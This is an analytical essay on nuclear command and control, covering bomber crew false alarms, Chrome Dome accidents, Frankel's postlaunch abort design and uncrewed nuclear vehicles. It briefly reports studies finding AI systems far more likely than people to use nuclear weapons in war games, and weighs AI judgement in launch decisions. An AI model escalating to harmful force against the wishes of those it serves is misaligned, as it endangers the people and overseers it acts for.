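An airborne crew helped clear up one false alarm. On 24 November 1961 SAC headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the three long-range warning radar sites. It could not tell whether this was an attack or a breakdown, so bomber crews across the United States started their engines, under instructions not to take off without further orders. The crew of a B-52 circling near the radar site at Thule reached the station by radio and reported that nothing had happened there. An overheated motor at a single relay station in Colorado had cut all the lines. The crew's report was valuable, but they had only asked a question and passed on the answer. An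 uncrewed aircraft carrying a radio relay would let headquarters contact the station directly.

Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains what the sensors would report if the attack were real. But the officers recognized the false alarm by checking the radars and satellites directly, and a program connected to those sensors could have done the same. SAC's staff had such a connection in 1980, but they still sent the crews to their aircraft. Lin's argument is stronger where the sensors themselves are wrong, since the program would then have to reason about things outside its data.

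An aircraft is a poor place for a crew or a program to judge whether a valid order was given in error. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a program built to predict a surprise nuclear attack has no real examples to learn from. The same is true of a program built to detect mistaken go codes, because none has ever reached a bomber. Current software can check that a code is valid and that the message came over the right channel, but it has no tested way to tell whether a president has been misinformed. A crew over the Arctic with a few radios would also be guessing.

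### Refusing a valid order

There is no documented case of an airborne crew refusing a valid order to use nuclear weapons, but crews have almost never received one. SAC never sent its bombers a go code, and the only crews ever ordered to use nuclear weapons in war, over Japan in August 1945, did so. The remaining evidence comes from lesser orders, which crews obeyed promptly in the false alarms described above.

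They expected to carry out the larger ones too. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response* quotes an airman named Letto, who flew in EB-47 jamming aircraft and was on ground alert on 22 October 1962. He decided that his family would probably not survive the first exchange, and he hoped that "we could complete enough of the mission" to support the aircraft that would follow at low level. This is one man's recollection from long afterwards, but he had been trained to think this way.

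Two former US officials said in a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Nukes and AI*, that the American system relies on crews obeying orders. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, said officials are highly confident that their people will follow a president's order to use nuclear weapons, and that this is why crews train so much. He thought Russia had automated part of its system partly because its leaders trusted their people less. Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the National Security Council, said the system was designed so that safety would not depend on one person refusing to turn a key because the order looked fake.

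Neither of the two best-known Soviet cases of restraint involved an aircraft. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Vasili Arkhipov was one of three officers on the submarine B-59 who voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo in October 1962, while the US Navy was dropping depth charges to force it to the surface, and he voted no. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when its computers reported five American missiles. He was under instructions to report any launch to the high command. *5 Cold War Close Calls* recounts that he judged the alarm false, partly because he knew the new satellite system was prone to mistakes.

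Neither Arkhipov nor Petrov had been ordered to use a nuclear weapon. Arkhipov had a vote, and Petrov had inside knowledge of the equipment that produced the warning. A bomber crew with an authenticated go code would have neither. To refuse, at least some of the crew would have to conclude, against their training, that the president was wrong or that the attack was indefensible whatever the facts. That could happen, and would be more likely if the order were obviously insane, but nobody can estimate the probability.

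Many writers who want humans to stay in control value human judgement. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that machines cannot replicate common sense, emotional awareness and moral judgement. He also found the language models of the time too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The second claim is likely to become outdated sooner, since models have improved quickly. But Shanahan is defending the human decision to launch, and a crew receives its orders after that decision.

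Engineers could try to build reluctance into software by writing a rule that makes the aircraft ignore a valid go code unless, say, sensors have confirmed a nuclear explosion on home territory. An air force would probably object that an enemy might learn to exploit the rule, the same objection officers raised to a stop code. Relying on an AI model to show restraint looks no better. McGuire said that recent studies had found AI systems much more likely than people to use nuclear weapons in war games. Vaddi replied that some games are deliberately set up to test what happens after nuclear use. How a model acts when playing a head of state is also doubtful evidence of how it would act when flying a bomber.

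### The crew as a source of unauthorized use

A crew able to withhold an attack may also be able to carry one out without orders. According to Burr, the former B-52 pilot Don Clawson wrote that the "total reliance" on bomber crews' integrity still amazed him. The commander at Kunsan who told Ellsberg he would launch without orders was describing the same weakness on the ground. Some fighter pilots had even more freedom. When the U-2 strayed over Siberia in October 1962, the United States sent F-102A interceptors with nuclear missiles to protect it, and any of their pilots could have fired one at his own discretion.

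Some protections, such as coded locks and procedures that need several people, limit what an individual can physically do. Others try to keep unsuitable individuals away from the weapons. According to Lin, the Defense Department's Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates everyone with nuclear weapons duties and can exclude people for drug use, drinking, money trouble, mental disorders, criminal conduct or misuse of computers. Lin thinks AI could help by flagging worrying information for human reviewers and by recognising authorised staff from behaviour such as the way they walk.

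Replacing the crew with software removes the requirement that crew members cooperate, because a single computer can carry out every step. Designers could keep some of that protection by requiring two independent computers to agree, or two people on the ground to send separate halves of the code. The second option keeps people involved, but only until they send the code.

Taking the crew off the aircraft also moves the insider threat to programmers, maintenance staff and whoever holds the codes. It changes how failures occur as well, because aircraft running the same program can all fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 crews has a one-in-20 chance of wrongly attacking, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one attacks is about 64 per cent, but the chance that all 20 do is negligible. Now suppose that 20 uncrewed aircraft run the same program,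 with a one-in-20 chance of a fault that sends them all to attack. There is then a 95 per cent chance that none attacks and a 5 per cent chance that all 20 do.

The shared program is safer in this example if a single stray bomber would be enough to start a general war, but the crews may be safer if leaders could explain and contain one attack but not 20. Real crews are not fully independent either, as the Kunsan commander's remark about his pilots suggests.

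### What armed flights cost

Early in the Cold War, bomber crews physically helped arm the bomb. Its nuclear material was in a separate capsule that had to be inserted before the bomb could produce a nuclear explosion, and crews rarely inserted it in flight. This helped keep early accidents from becoming worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) describes a 1957 accident in which a bomb fell through the closed doors of a B-36 coming in to land in New Mexico. The conventional explosive blew a crater 25 feet wide, but the capsule was not in the bomb.

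Head Start, the 1958 airborne alert test, was the first exercise with "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material already inside and new features to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Burr reports that John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission still wanted the test confined to one base, so that if a crash on take-off or landing scattered radioactive material, it would contaminate only that base.

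Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 nuclear weapons accidents involving Air Force aircraft between February 1950 and January 1968. The table lists the five B-52 crashes that the magazine links to Chrome Dome, SAC's airborne alert from 1961 to 1968.

| Date and place | What brought the aircraft down | What happened to the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961, Goldsboro, North Carolina | The right wing failed | One bomb came down by parachute; the other broke up, and part of it containing uranium sank into farmland and was never recovered |
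| March 1961, Yuba City, California | Cabin pressure failed; the crew flew low, used too much fuel and could not reach the tanker | Two weapons broke loose on impact; neither exploded |
| January 1964, near Grantsville, Maryland | Turbulence in a blizzard tore off the tail | Two bombs lay in the wreckage, relatively intact |
| January 1966, Palomares, Spain | The bomber struck the boom of its refuelling tanker | Three bombs fell on land, and plutonium escaped; the Navy recovered the fourth from the sea 11 weeks later |
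| January 1968, Thule, Greenland | Extra seat cushions too near a heat source caught fire | All four bombs disintegrated on the ice |

Crewed flights also put the people aboard at risk. Three of the five men on the Maryland flight died, two of them on the ground in the snow after baling out. Six of the seven people aboard survived the Thule crash. The bombs there had held more than 13 pounds of plutonium, and about 700 people from 70 agencies worked on the clean-up, shipping 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water to the United States. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory.

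The Thule crash could also have caused a false warning of attack. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, the B-52 relayed messages from the warning radar there, as a back-up to the station's own radio. A third link was an alarm that detected nuclear explosions. The list's author believes that the conventional explosive in the bombs could have set off a nuclear explosion. If that had happened close to the base, both radio links would have gone dead and the alarm would have signalled an explosion, as in a Soviet attack. The route map that the president had approved showed no flights near Thule.

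Two of the five accidents would probably not have happened in the same way to an uncrewed bomber, which has no seat cushions and needs no cabin pressure for a crew. The wing failure and the storm could have destroyed an aircraft with nobody in it. Palomares is less clear, because the bomber approached the tanker slightly too fast, and software might have judged the speed better. Most of the danger therefore came from keeping armed aircraft in the air, and uncrewed aircraft crash too. SAC avoided this danger after Thule by keeping its alert bombers on the ground with their crews nearby. Ground alert needed many crews. To staff its enlarged ground alert in 1961, SAC set a ratio of 1.8 crews for every aircraft, according to Strategic Air Command (1991).

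### Gaining time without a crew

In 1979 and 1980 SAC could ready its bombers without committing to an attack, which left commanders free to check the warning. Vaddi similarly says the American system is meant to give the president as much time and the best information possible. For a president who is about to make a mistake, a ten-hour flight during which headquarters can find a faulty chip is probably more useful than a small chance that the crew will refuse.

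An uncrewed aircraft could provide those hours if it followed the turn-back rule and still accepted a recall after receiving the go code. Neither function requires advanced AI. Shanahan warns that it is much harder to enforce limits on advanced AI agents, programs that act on their own initiative, than to direct them towards a task. A simple rule that engineers can test exhaustively is a safer way to hold back a nuclear weapon than a system that makes its own judgements.

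Horowitz and colleagues suggest that uncrewed aircraft able to stay up for several days could let leaders send signals in a crisis and give them less reason to fear losing their forces on the ground. But they argue that sending such aircraft on patrol would in effect delegate the decision to start a nuclear war to a radio link and onboard automation. This seems too strong for an aircraft whose weapons stay locked until a human sends the code, but closer to true for one that carries its own unlocking codes or continues to its target when the link fails. They are more convincing when they say that nobody aboard has physical control of the weapons, and that automation that flies the aircraft home cannot always guarantee control.

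McGuire would be comfortable with a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. He suggests they might add little strategic benefit, since missiles and crewed aircraft can already do the job. Whether the rule would cover an uncrewed bomber that waits for a human go code depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Even if allowed, the bomber would have to bring its weapons back and land them safely after every false alarm, including when a fault or bad weather closes the base it was programmed to return to. A crew can talk to controllers, look at the runway and choose somewhere else to land.

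## Adding an abort to a ballistic missile

A bomber can turn back because it still has wings, engines and fuel, or can refuel from a tanker, but a ballistic missile has thrust only at the start of its flight. According to *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), the engines of a land-based missile burn for about five minutes and lift it above the atmosphere. The warheads then coast for 20 to 25 minutes along an arc set by their speed and direction when the engines stopped. Each warhead is inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that shields it from heat, and falls back through the atmosphere in about a minute.

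No radio message could recall a ballistic missile, because nothing aboard could turn it round and land it. An abort would be possible, because destroying or disarming a warhead takes no fuel. It needs a receiver, a code and a mechanism for the code to trigger, and engineers have fitted all of these to test missiles for decades.

### Why operational missiles have no destruct charge

A missile that goes astray in a flight test could fall on a town, so engineers attach explosives to the airframe, and a range safety officer on the ground can set them off by radio. One officer came within seconds of destroying the third Trident II submarine missile during its test. Space launchers carry similar charges, and an officer used them to destroy the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle broke up.

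The journalist Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control*, his history of nuclear weapons accidents, that SAC refused to put such charges on operational missiles because the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in flight. Allen and Levin quote this passage, along with Schlosser's account of General Power, the SAC commander, who warned of a "fail-disable potential" that would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon, or make it useless. They present Power's words as an objection to any recall or self-destruct mechanism. But the phrase could equally describe other safety devices, including a lock that stops a missile from firing, so Schlosser's own sentence about SAC's refusal is better evidence.

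Blair reviewed the book and found it impressively accurate. None of the 25 corrections and clarifications in *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) concerns the passage about destruct charges, but one responds to Schlosser's claim that nobody could alter, slow or stop the war plan once it was in motion. Blair answered that all the forces held the termination codes he later described to The Diplomat, and that a termination order would have set a time for launches and strikes to cease. Among missiles, such an order could only have held back those still in their silos or submarines.

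The Air Force worried about accidental launches and tried to prevent them before ignition. In 1961 a committee under James Fletcher, later the head of NASA, examined the new Minuteman system and reported its findings in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). The committee thought Minuteman more dangerous than SAC's aircraft because 50 missiles could launch at once. Engineers had calculated very small probabilities of an accidental launch. The committee replied that the chance that the engineers had overlooked the worst fault was quite likely much higher, so "probabilities that small have very little meaning".

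The committee's main recommendation was a launch enable system, separate from the command network, that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived over SAC's alert system. Commanders could also have used it to interrupt a "ripple", a series of missiles fired one after another, if they learned that the first one or two had been launched by mistake. Other proposals included erasing the codes when anyone opened critical equipment, and a barrier to stop the two launch officers seeing each other while they carried out a launch. None of the recommendations in the published part of the summary would stop a missile that had already been launched.

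### How Frankel's abort would work

The most detailed public design for postlaunch destruct came almost thirty years later, in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* by the University of Pennsylvania physicist Sherman Frankel (1990). The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that each would try to destroy or render harmless a weapon it launched by accident, but the United States had deployed nothing that could do so in flight. Frankel looked for an official study of the idea in the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former officials, including the former defense secretaries Harold Brown and Robert McNamara, but found none.

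The owner must know at once when one of its missiles has been launched. Radar near the missile field, sensors beside the silos or circuits in the launch control centre could report this. Early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhausts, already covered American launches as well as Soviet ones. Frankel relied on these satellites and on radar aboard other ships to detect launches from submarines.

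Only people with authority to order a launch can say that a launch was unauthorized, so they must also have the authority to destroy the missile. Frankel added that where a command level has no authority to launch, different people should handle the launching and the destroying. He also held that if the authority to launch passes down to a lower level in a crisis, the authority to destroy must pass down with it.

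Because the Earth is curved, a ground station cannot directly reach a missile halfway to Russia. Frankel proposed sending the abort code through two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Each would carry a 40 cm dish. He then calculated how powerful the transmitter would have to be.

The amount of data is tiny. Frankel assumed 50 different codes, enough for a squadron of Minuteman missiles, each 32 binary digits (bits) long and sent six times, which makes 9,600 bits. He allowed ten minutes for the missiles to receive them and assumed that the transmitter would be silent for nine-tenths of that time, so the bits had to go out in 60 seconds, at 160 a second. Random electrical noise in a receiver grows with temperature and with the rate at which it takes in data:

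noise = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 kelvin × 160 per second ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts

The power arriving at the missile depends on the transmitter's power *P*, on how tightly the dish concentrates the beam (158 times, for a beam that covers the whole Earth), on the effective area *A* of the missile's small antenna (about 8 square centimetres at a wavelength of 10 cm) and on the distance *R*, taken as 42,000 km:

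received power = *P* × 158 × *A* ÷ 4π*R*²

Frankel asked for a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, ten times the usual margin, to cover losses in the equipment. Solving for *P* gives about 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. His arithmetic is correct, and the radio link is not the obstacle. He expected most of the cost to come from deploying the satellites and from fitting antennas and receivers into the re-entry vehicles.

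**Keeping the code secret.** The destruct code is a random number that matches one stored in the missile. A 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and the receiver would accept only a limited number of tries. With 100 tries, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 2 in 100 million chance of guessing the code. Frankel said only that the chance was far below one in a million. If an enemy broadcast the same 100 guesses to 400 missiles with different codes, its chance of destroying at least one would still be only about 9 in a million.

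Guessing is therefore no threat, but interception might be, since Frankel wanted the codes changed regularly. The missile would generate each new code, scramble it with a secret key that it and the control centre already held, and send the result to the control centre. For example, if the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the missile compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends 010011. The control centre compares that number with the key in the same way and gets back 011010. The line can be insecure, because someone who intercepts the message but lacks the key learns nothing about the code, provided that the key is never reused.

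The charges already used in tests would destroy a missile during the first few minutes of flight, but Frankel thought that detecting the launch and deciding what to do could easily take longer. He therefore expected that most missiles would be destroyed in space, near the highest point of their path.

The cheapest method is a signal that disarms the warhead, but the disarmed warhead would keep coming and look the same on the target country's radar. Conventional explosives strong enough to break up the re-entry vehicle would show on radar, but a cheating owner could stage such an explosion and leave the warhead intact. Frankel's surest proof was a deliberately weak nuclear explosion of the warhead itself, which would emit X-rays that satellites could detect. Whatever the method, the owner would have to tell the target country immediately that the launch was unauthorized, and give the missile's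 position, time and course so that the target country could watch its destruction.

### The disable code

Frankel answered Power's objection by proposing a second code that would switch the abort off. In peacetime and during a crisis, the missiles would accept the destruct code. Once the government had irrevocably decided to attack, it could send the disable code before or after the launch order. The missiles would then ignore any destruct signal, including one sent by an enemy with stolen codes. Nobody could switch the abort back on remotely.

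The disable code largely meets the fear of sabotage, but it weakens the protection against mistaken use. A president who believes that Russian warheads are on their way has every reason to think the launch decision is final, and officers afraid of stolen codes would press for the disable code to be sent at once. After that, a launch on a false alarm would be as irreversible as it is today. Frankel saw part of the problem and wrote that the control centre would be free to send the disable code after a legitimate launch order, but not after a launch on warning. The safeguard therefore depends on leaders holding back the code when they are most frightened. According to Ellsberg, SAC's officers left out a stop code for bombers in the late 1950s partly because they feared that the president would use it. Officers with the same fear would want the disable code sent early.

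### How much time an abort would give

The table shows how long commanders would have to notice an error, counting from ignition. It uses Allen and Levin's flight times of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and about 15 minutes for a submarine missile, and assumes that both burn their engines for five minutes and reach their highest point halfway through the flight. During re-entry, a layer of hot, electrically charged gas surrounds the vehicle and blocks radio, so the table assumes that no order can get through in the last minute. Under Frankel's timetable, each missile's code comes up once every 100 seconds, so an order has to go out at least 100 seconds before re-entry.

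| Stage of flight | Land-based missile: minute | Time left to notice an error | Submarine missile: minute | Time left to notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition | 0 | 27 minutes | 0 | 12 minutes |
| Engines stop | 5 | 22 minutes | 5 | 7 minutes |
| Highest point | 15 | 12 minutes | 7.5 | 5 minutes |
| Last useful abort order | 27 | None | 12 | None |
| Re-entry begins | 29 | None | 14 | None |
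| Impact | 30 | None | 15 | None |

These are upper limits. If all six transmissions had to arrive, the last order would have to go out by minute 19 for a land-based missile and by minute 4 for a submarine missile. Allen and Levin think that a signal might also get through in the few seconds between the end of the radio blackout and the explosion, which is too little time to plan on. Submarine missile flights can also be shorter. The physicist Richard Garwin put them at ten to fifteen minutes in an interview for a television history (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987*). A ten-minute flight would leave about seven minutes to notice an error.

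The figures for land-based missiles are better than they look when the mistake is a false warning of attack. In the earlier example, the warning comes at minute 0 and the president orders a launch at minute 15. The missiles leave at about minute 17, and the error is obvious at minute 30, when no Russian missiles land. The last useful abort order is at minute 44, so commanders have 14 minutes to accept what has happened and send the code. If the president had taken only five minutes to decide, they would still have about four. The American missiles take as long to fly as the supposed Russian ones and start later, so proof of the error always comes before they land.

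Submarine crews would gain less, but they would also fire later. If they took 15 to 20 minutes to carry out the order, as Blair and his co-authors estimated, they would fire at about minute 30 to 35. The alarm would have proved false by then, and an ordinary cancellation might reach a submarine in time.

The proof at minute 30 applies only to false alarms. If the government had blamed the wrong country for a real attack, the warheads' arrival would not correct the mistake. Officers cleared the known American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 much sooner, by checking the sensors within minutes, so an abort would have mattered only if a president had ordered a launch almost immediately.

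### Garwin, Allen and Levin, and the Sentinel missile

Frankel cites an earlier discussion of how a destruct system would affect a launch under attack, a 1979 article by Garwin in the journal *International Security*. The article proposed launching under attack as a remedy for the vulnerability of Minuteman silos. According to the National Security Archive, Garwin thought that the ability to launch under attack strengthened deterrence. A missile is less dangerous to fire early if its owner can destroy it after launch.

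Allen and Levin revived the proposal in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in September 2024. They want a one-way radio link, which would let the missile receive an order but not transmit, included in the Pentagon's estimated $140 billion programme to replace Minuteman III with a new missile, Sentinel. Depending on the stage of flight, an order could destroy the rocket during its climb, send it into outer space or disarm the warhead.

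They argue that electronics and cryptography have improved enormously since SAC refused. They consider the rate at which navigation satellites already transmit, about 50 bits a second, more than enough. At that rate a 32-bit code takes two-thirds of a second to send, and a 128-bit code, which nobody could guess, takes less than three seconds. They would load the codes immediately before launch, so that an enemy who had the whole design would still lack the codes.

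Allen and Levin assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, and suggest stronger protection for the supply of microchips. Levin may have a commercial interest in such protection, since his company, Amida Technology Solutions, has reposted the article on its website. But Frankel, who had no company to promote, had reached much the same conclusion about the radio link. Allen and Levin do not explain how the target country would know that a warhead was dead, which Frankel treated as essential.

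The Air Force is not known to have answered the proposal publicly, and there is no public sign that Sentinel will have an abort. One would be far easier to include before the missile enters service than to add later. The Fletcher committee complained of delay with Minuteman in 1961, saying that the Air Force could have adopted all the committee's safety proposals two or three years earlier. It is unclear whether Soviet missiles ever carried self-destruct devices for use in war, or whether Russian ones do now. Frankel, who wanted both governments to study the idea, mentions none.

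### Stolen codes, faulty receivers and a doubtful enemy

Power's objection is strongest when a spy steals the codes, because no mathematical safeguard can protect a code that someone hands over. Frankel argued that missile fields were secure military sites, already protected against espionage. But years before Frankel wrote, Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander of a Titan II missile crew, had given the Soviet Union launch codes and attack options. Blair says the same material served the whole nuclear force and included a word that appeared in every order to carry out the war plan. Soviet eavesdroppers who knew the word could have detected an attack order before American crews had finished authenticating it.

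Frankel's precautions would limit the damage from another spy like Cooke. A spy at one missile field would get only that field's codes. At higher levels of command, the government could split each code into parts and keep them at separate centres, so that several people would have to betray it. If only the land-based missiles had an abort, an enemy who had stolen every code would still face about 970 warheads on submarine missiles, compared with 400 on land. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". No design can promise that, and Cooke showed that the present system can't either.

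Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with postlaunch destruct, mainly because it would make the weapon more complex. They were even more opposed to permissive action links on their missiles, which could stop them from firing at all. An abort system can fail by ignoring a genuine code or by destroying a missile when nobody has sent one. Requiring more checks makes the second failure rarer, but each check adds a way for a genuine abort to fail. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines Strategic Command's rules for the operational testing of nuclear weapon systems. An abort system would have to pass such tests. Engineers have long experience with similar hardware in range safety equipment, but not with a receiver inside a re-entry vehicle.

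The hardest objection is that the target country may not believe what it is told. Frankel's nuclear proof could also cause harm, since an explosion high above a country can disable electronics. Blair, who served in the Looking Glass unit, says that this made the airborne command post highly vulnerable. Russian officers who detected a nuclear explosion in space during a crisis might think an attack had begun. Russia might tolerate one small explosion announced in advance. But if the United States had launched 400 missiles by mistake, it would have to set off hundreds of explosions or ask Russia to trust radar evidence that Frankel thought could be faked.

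### Unauthorized launches

An abort works best against a missile launched without orders. Commanders know at once that they gave no order, so they can use most of the 27 minutes to abort it. The rogue crew or faulty circuit that caused the launch does not control the destruct code. Such a launch would probably involve one missile or a few, and the president could tell the target country exactly what had happened.

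Some evidence supports a safeguard of this kind. Blair reports that before 1977 Minuteman crews needed no unlock codes to fire. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force secretary assured President Kennedy that the first Minutemen in Montana would take hours to launch, but according to the National Security Archive, crews could have launched them immediately. On 10 January 1984, a guidance computer fault caused a Minuteman III crew to receive a message that their three-warhead missile was starting its own launch sequence. Security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid, though an abort would be a better remedy. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk, but War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* points out that the Air Force had a procedure for parking the truck because it knew the risk was not zero.

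In the 1990s a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over the main radio transmitter that sends launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Blair says the Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. He says the Air Force did not make the same change for its Minuteman crews, because in a surprise attack their missiles might be destroyed during the delay. An abort could allow a second check on Minuteman launches without delaying them, provided that the hackers had not also reached the system that sends the destruct code.

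Stronger safeguards before launch have reduced what an abort could add. Minuteman crews now need an unlock code. If a single crew votes to launch without the others, its squadron fires only after a timer of at least half an hour runs out, and any other surviving crew can veto the launch in the meantime. This arrangement, which Blair described in 2014, leaves one disloyal crew little chance of success. An abort would still be useful against unforeseen dangers, the Fletcher committee's main worry.

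Delegated authority is a weak point in Frankel's design. Blair writes that Power had no doubt he could send the go code himself if he lost contact with President Kennedy. Kennedy had neither renewed nor cancelled Eisenhower's instructions. Under Frankel's rule, the authority to destroy passes down with the authority to launch, so a general in Power's position would have controlled both, and the abort would have stopped the attack only if he changed his mind.

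The target country might also respond before it heard from Washington. In January 1995 a single Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian warning. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, but a Russian general who was on duty told Blair that the alarm was over before anyone contacted Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin later staged the episode to look tough. A government that wanted its explanation believed would have to give it within a few minutes of an unauthorized launch, long before the missile reached the point where Frankel wanted to destroy it.

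### Mistaken launches and launch on warning

To abort a mistaken launch, the people who ordered it would have to accept that the warning they believed was false while hundreds of missiles were in the air. If minute 30 passed without any explosions, that would probably persuade them, and the missiles could still receive the abort code. An abort would therefore be useful in the false alarms that von Hippel fears most, though he did not propose one. His remedy is to eliminate land-based missiles.

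Russia's reaction is a greater difficulty. In the example above, American missiles leave at minute 17, and Russian satellites would see them within a minute or so. By the time the United States discovers its error at minute 30, Russian leaders have been watching a mass attack approach for about 13 minutes and may have launched their own missiles. The National Security Archive notes that President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia plans to strike back on warning. An American abort at minute 31 would save Russian cities, but Russian missiles could already be on their way to the United States. In that case, the mistake would still end in a nuclear attack unless Russia also had an abort and trusted the American explanation enough to use it.

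Frankel thought that postlaunch destruct would make launch on warning a more credible deterrent, because an enemy might otherwise doubt that any president would fire in the few minutes available. An abort would give the president about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to reach a correct assessment. Supporters of prompt launch would presumably welcome that. According to War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, the option to launch on attack creates the uncertainty needed to deter a first strike, and it would matter more if Russia deployed many more warheads than the United States. Officials who opposed prompt launch wanted to avoid such a rushed decision entirely. A Carter administration critique in the Archive's collection accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but said that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have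 to do so".

Being able to abort a missile may make a president more willing to launch it. Frankel mentions a fear that a president might "play chicken", launching missiles to frighten an opponent and then destroying them. He thought 40 years of nuclear history made this unrealistic. That history is weak evidence, because no president in those years had missiles he could destroy after launch. A less dramatic risk is that a president facing a doubtful warning would launch first and check the warning afterwards.

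Suppose that an abort works nine times out of ten. It then reduces the number of mistaken attacks that reach their targets as long as leaders do not become ten times as likely to launch on a false alarm. But suppose also that in three out of ten successful aborts the other side has already fired back. Out of 100 mistaken launches, 10 get through and 27 of the other 90 provoke an attack, so 37 end in disaster. The abort now does harm if leaders become more than about 2.7 times as likely to launch. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows that the result depends more on how leaders on both sides behave than on how well the receiver works.

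An abort would not stop a president who has accurate information and intends to attack. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past American reforms sought to prevent unauthorized launches, while current proposals focus on preventing an unwise first strike. A president who had ordered such a strike would also hold the destruct and disable codes.

The main alternative to adding an abort is to stop planning to launch so quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that taking land-based missiles off high alert and removing rapid-launch options from US plans would reduce the risk of nuclear use and still leave a robust deterrent. A missile that stays in its silo until the government is certain an attack is real needs no destruct code to undo a false alarm, and it gives Russian leaders no launch to react to. However, a real attack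 might destroy many of the missiles before anyone could fire them. Waiting protects against mistaken use more dependably than an abort, because it does not require an enemy to believe an explanation during what looks like a nuclear attack. An abort would still be worth having in case a missile launched itself, which waiting would not prevent.

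## Uncrewed nuclear vehicles: what exists and what is proposed

After launching a ballistic missile, a state has at most about half an hour to discover that it made a mistake. An uncrewed vehicle that flies or travels underwater to its target may take hours or days, long enough to clear up almost any false alarm. But for most of the systems described here, nobody outside the programmes knows whether an order can reach the vehicle after launch.

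*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) points out that a person who launches a nuclear missile has decided to carry out a nuclear strike, but a person who launches a recoverable drone may not have. The drone could go on patrol as a warning, or to be in position for a later order. In this respect it resembles a bomber on Positive Control, whereas a cruise missile resembles a Minuteman. Russia's newest vehicles are harder to classify because they are not expected to return but may be able to stay out for a long time.

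The figures for the Russian and North Korean vehicles in the table are government claims or published estimates. The table includes the B-21, a crewed bomber, because its designers allowed for flight without a crew.

| Vehicle | Distance and time in transit | Can it wait or circle? | Can an order reach it after launch? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM-86B cruise missile (US) | 2,400 km in about 3 hours | Only while its fuel lasts | No radio link publicly described | In service |
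| AGM-181 cruise missile (US) | Secret | Unknown | Unknown | In development |
| Burevestnik cruise missile (Russia) | 14,000 km in 15 hours, in a test | Possibly | Unknown | In testing |
| Poseidon torpedo (Russia) | 7,400 km in 57 hours at 70 knots | Possibly | Unknown | In testing |
| Haeil underwater craft (North Korea) | 1,000 km in 71 hours, in a test | It has followed a looping course | Unknown | Tested; deployment unknown |
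| B-21 bomber (US), with its crew | 12,000 km in about 14 hours | Yes | Yes | In testing; service planned for 2027 |

No government is publicly known to have claimed that any of the first five can be recalled.

### Cruise missiles launched from bombers

The AGM-86B missile is the closest thing to an uncrewed nuclear aircraft that the United States has in service. B-52 crews have trained with it since the early 1980s. Its pre-programmed route can include detours to avoid air defences, but circling would be useful only if the missile could receive an order while it waited.

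The Air Force plans to bring the AGM-181 into service around 2030. Whether it will have a receiver is secret. Frankel's abort would be easier to build into a cruise missile than into a ballistic one, because a cruise missile flies for hours and has no re-entry to block the signal. Power's objection that an enemy might steal the codes would still apply.

The inability to recall missiles after launch has caused less concern with cruise missiles than with silo-based missiles, probably because a crew carries cruise missiles for most of the journey. Burevestnik and Poseidon would travel the whole way without a crew.

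### Burevestnik

Burevestnik ("storm petrel") is a Russian cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said that it would have unlimited range. Kimball reports that Russia tested it on 21 October 2025, in what a military official called its first long-range flight test. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, said that the missile had flown 14,000 km in 15 hours and could go further. That is an average of about 930 km/h, which is plausible for a subsonic missile. According to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*, many Western experts are sceptical of Burevestnik because a nuclear engine could be very unreliable. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and abandoned them as too hazardous.

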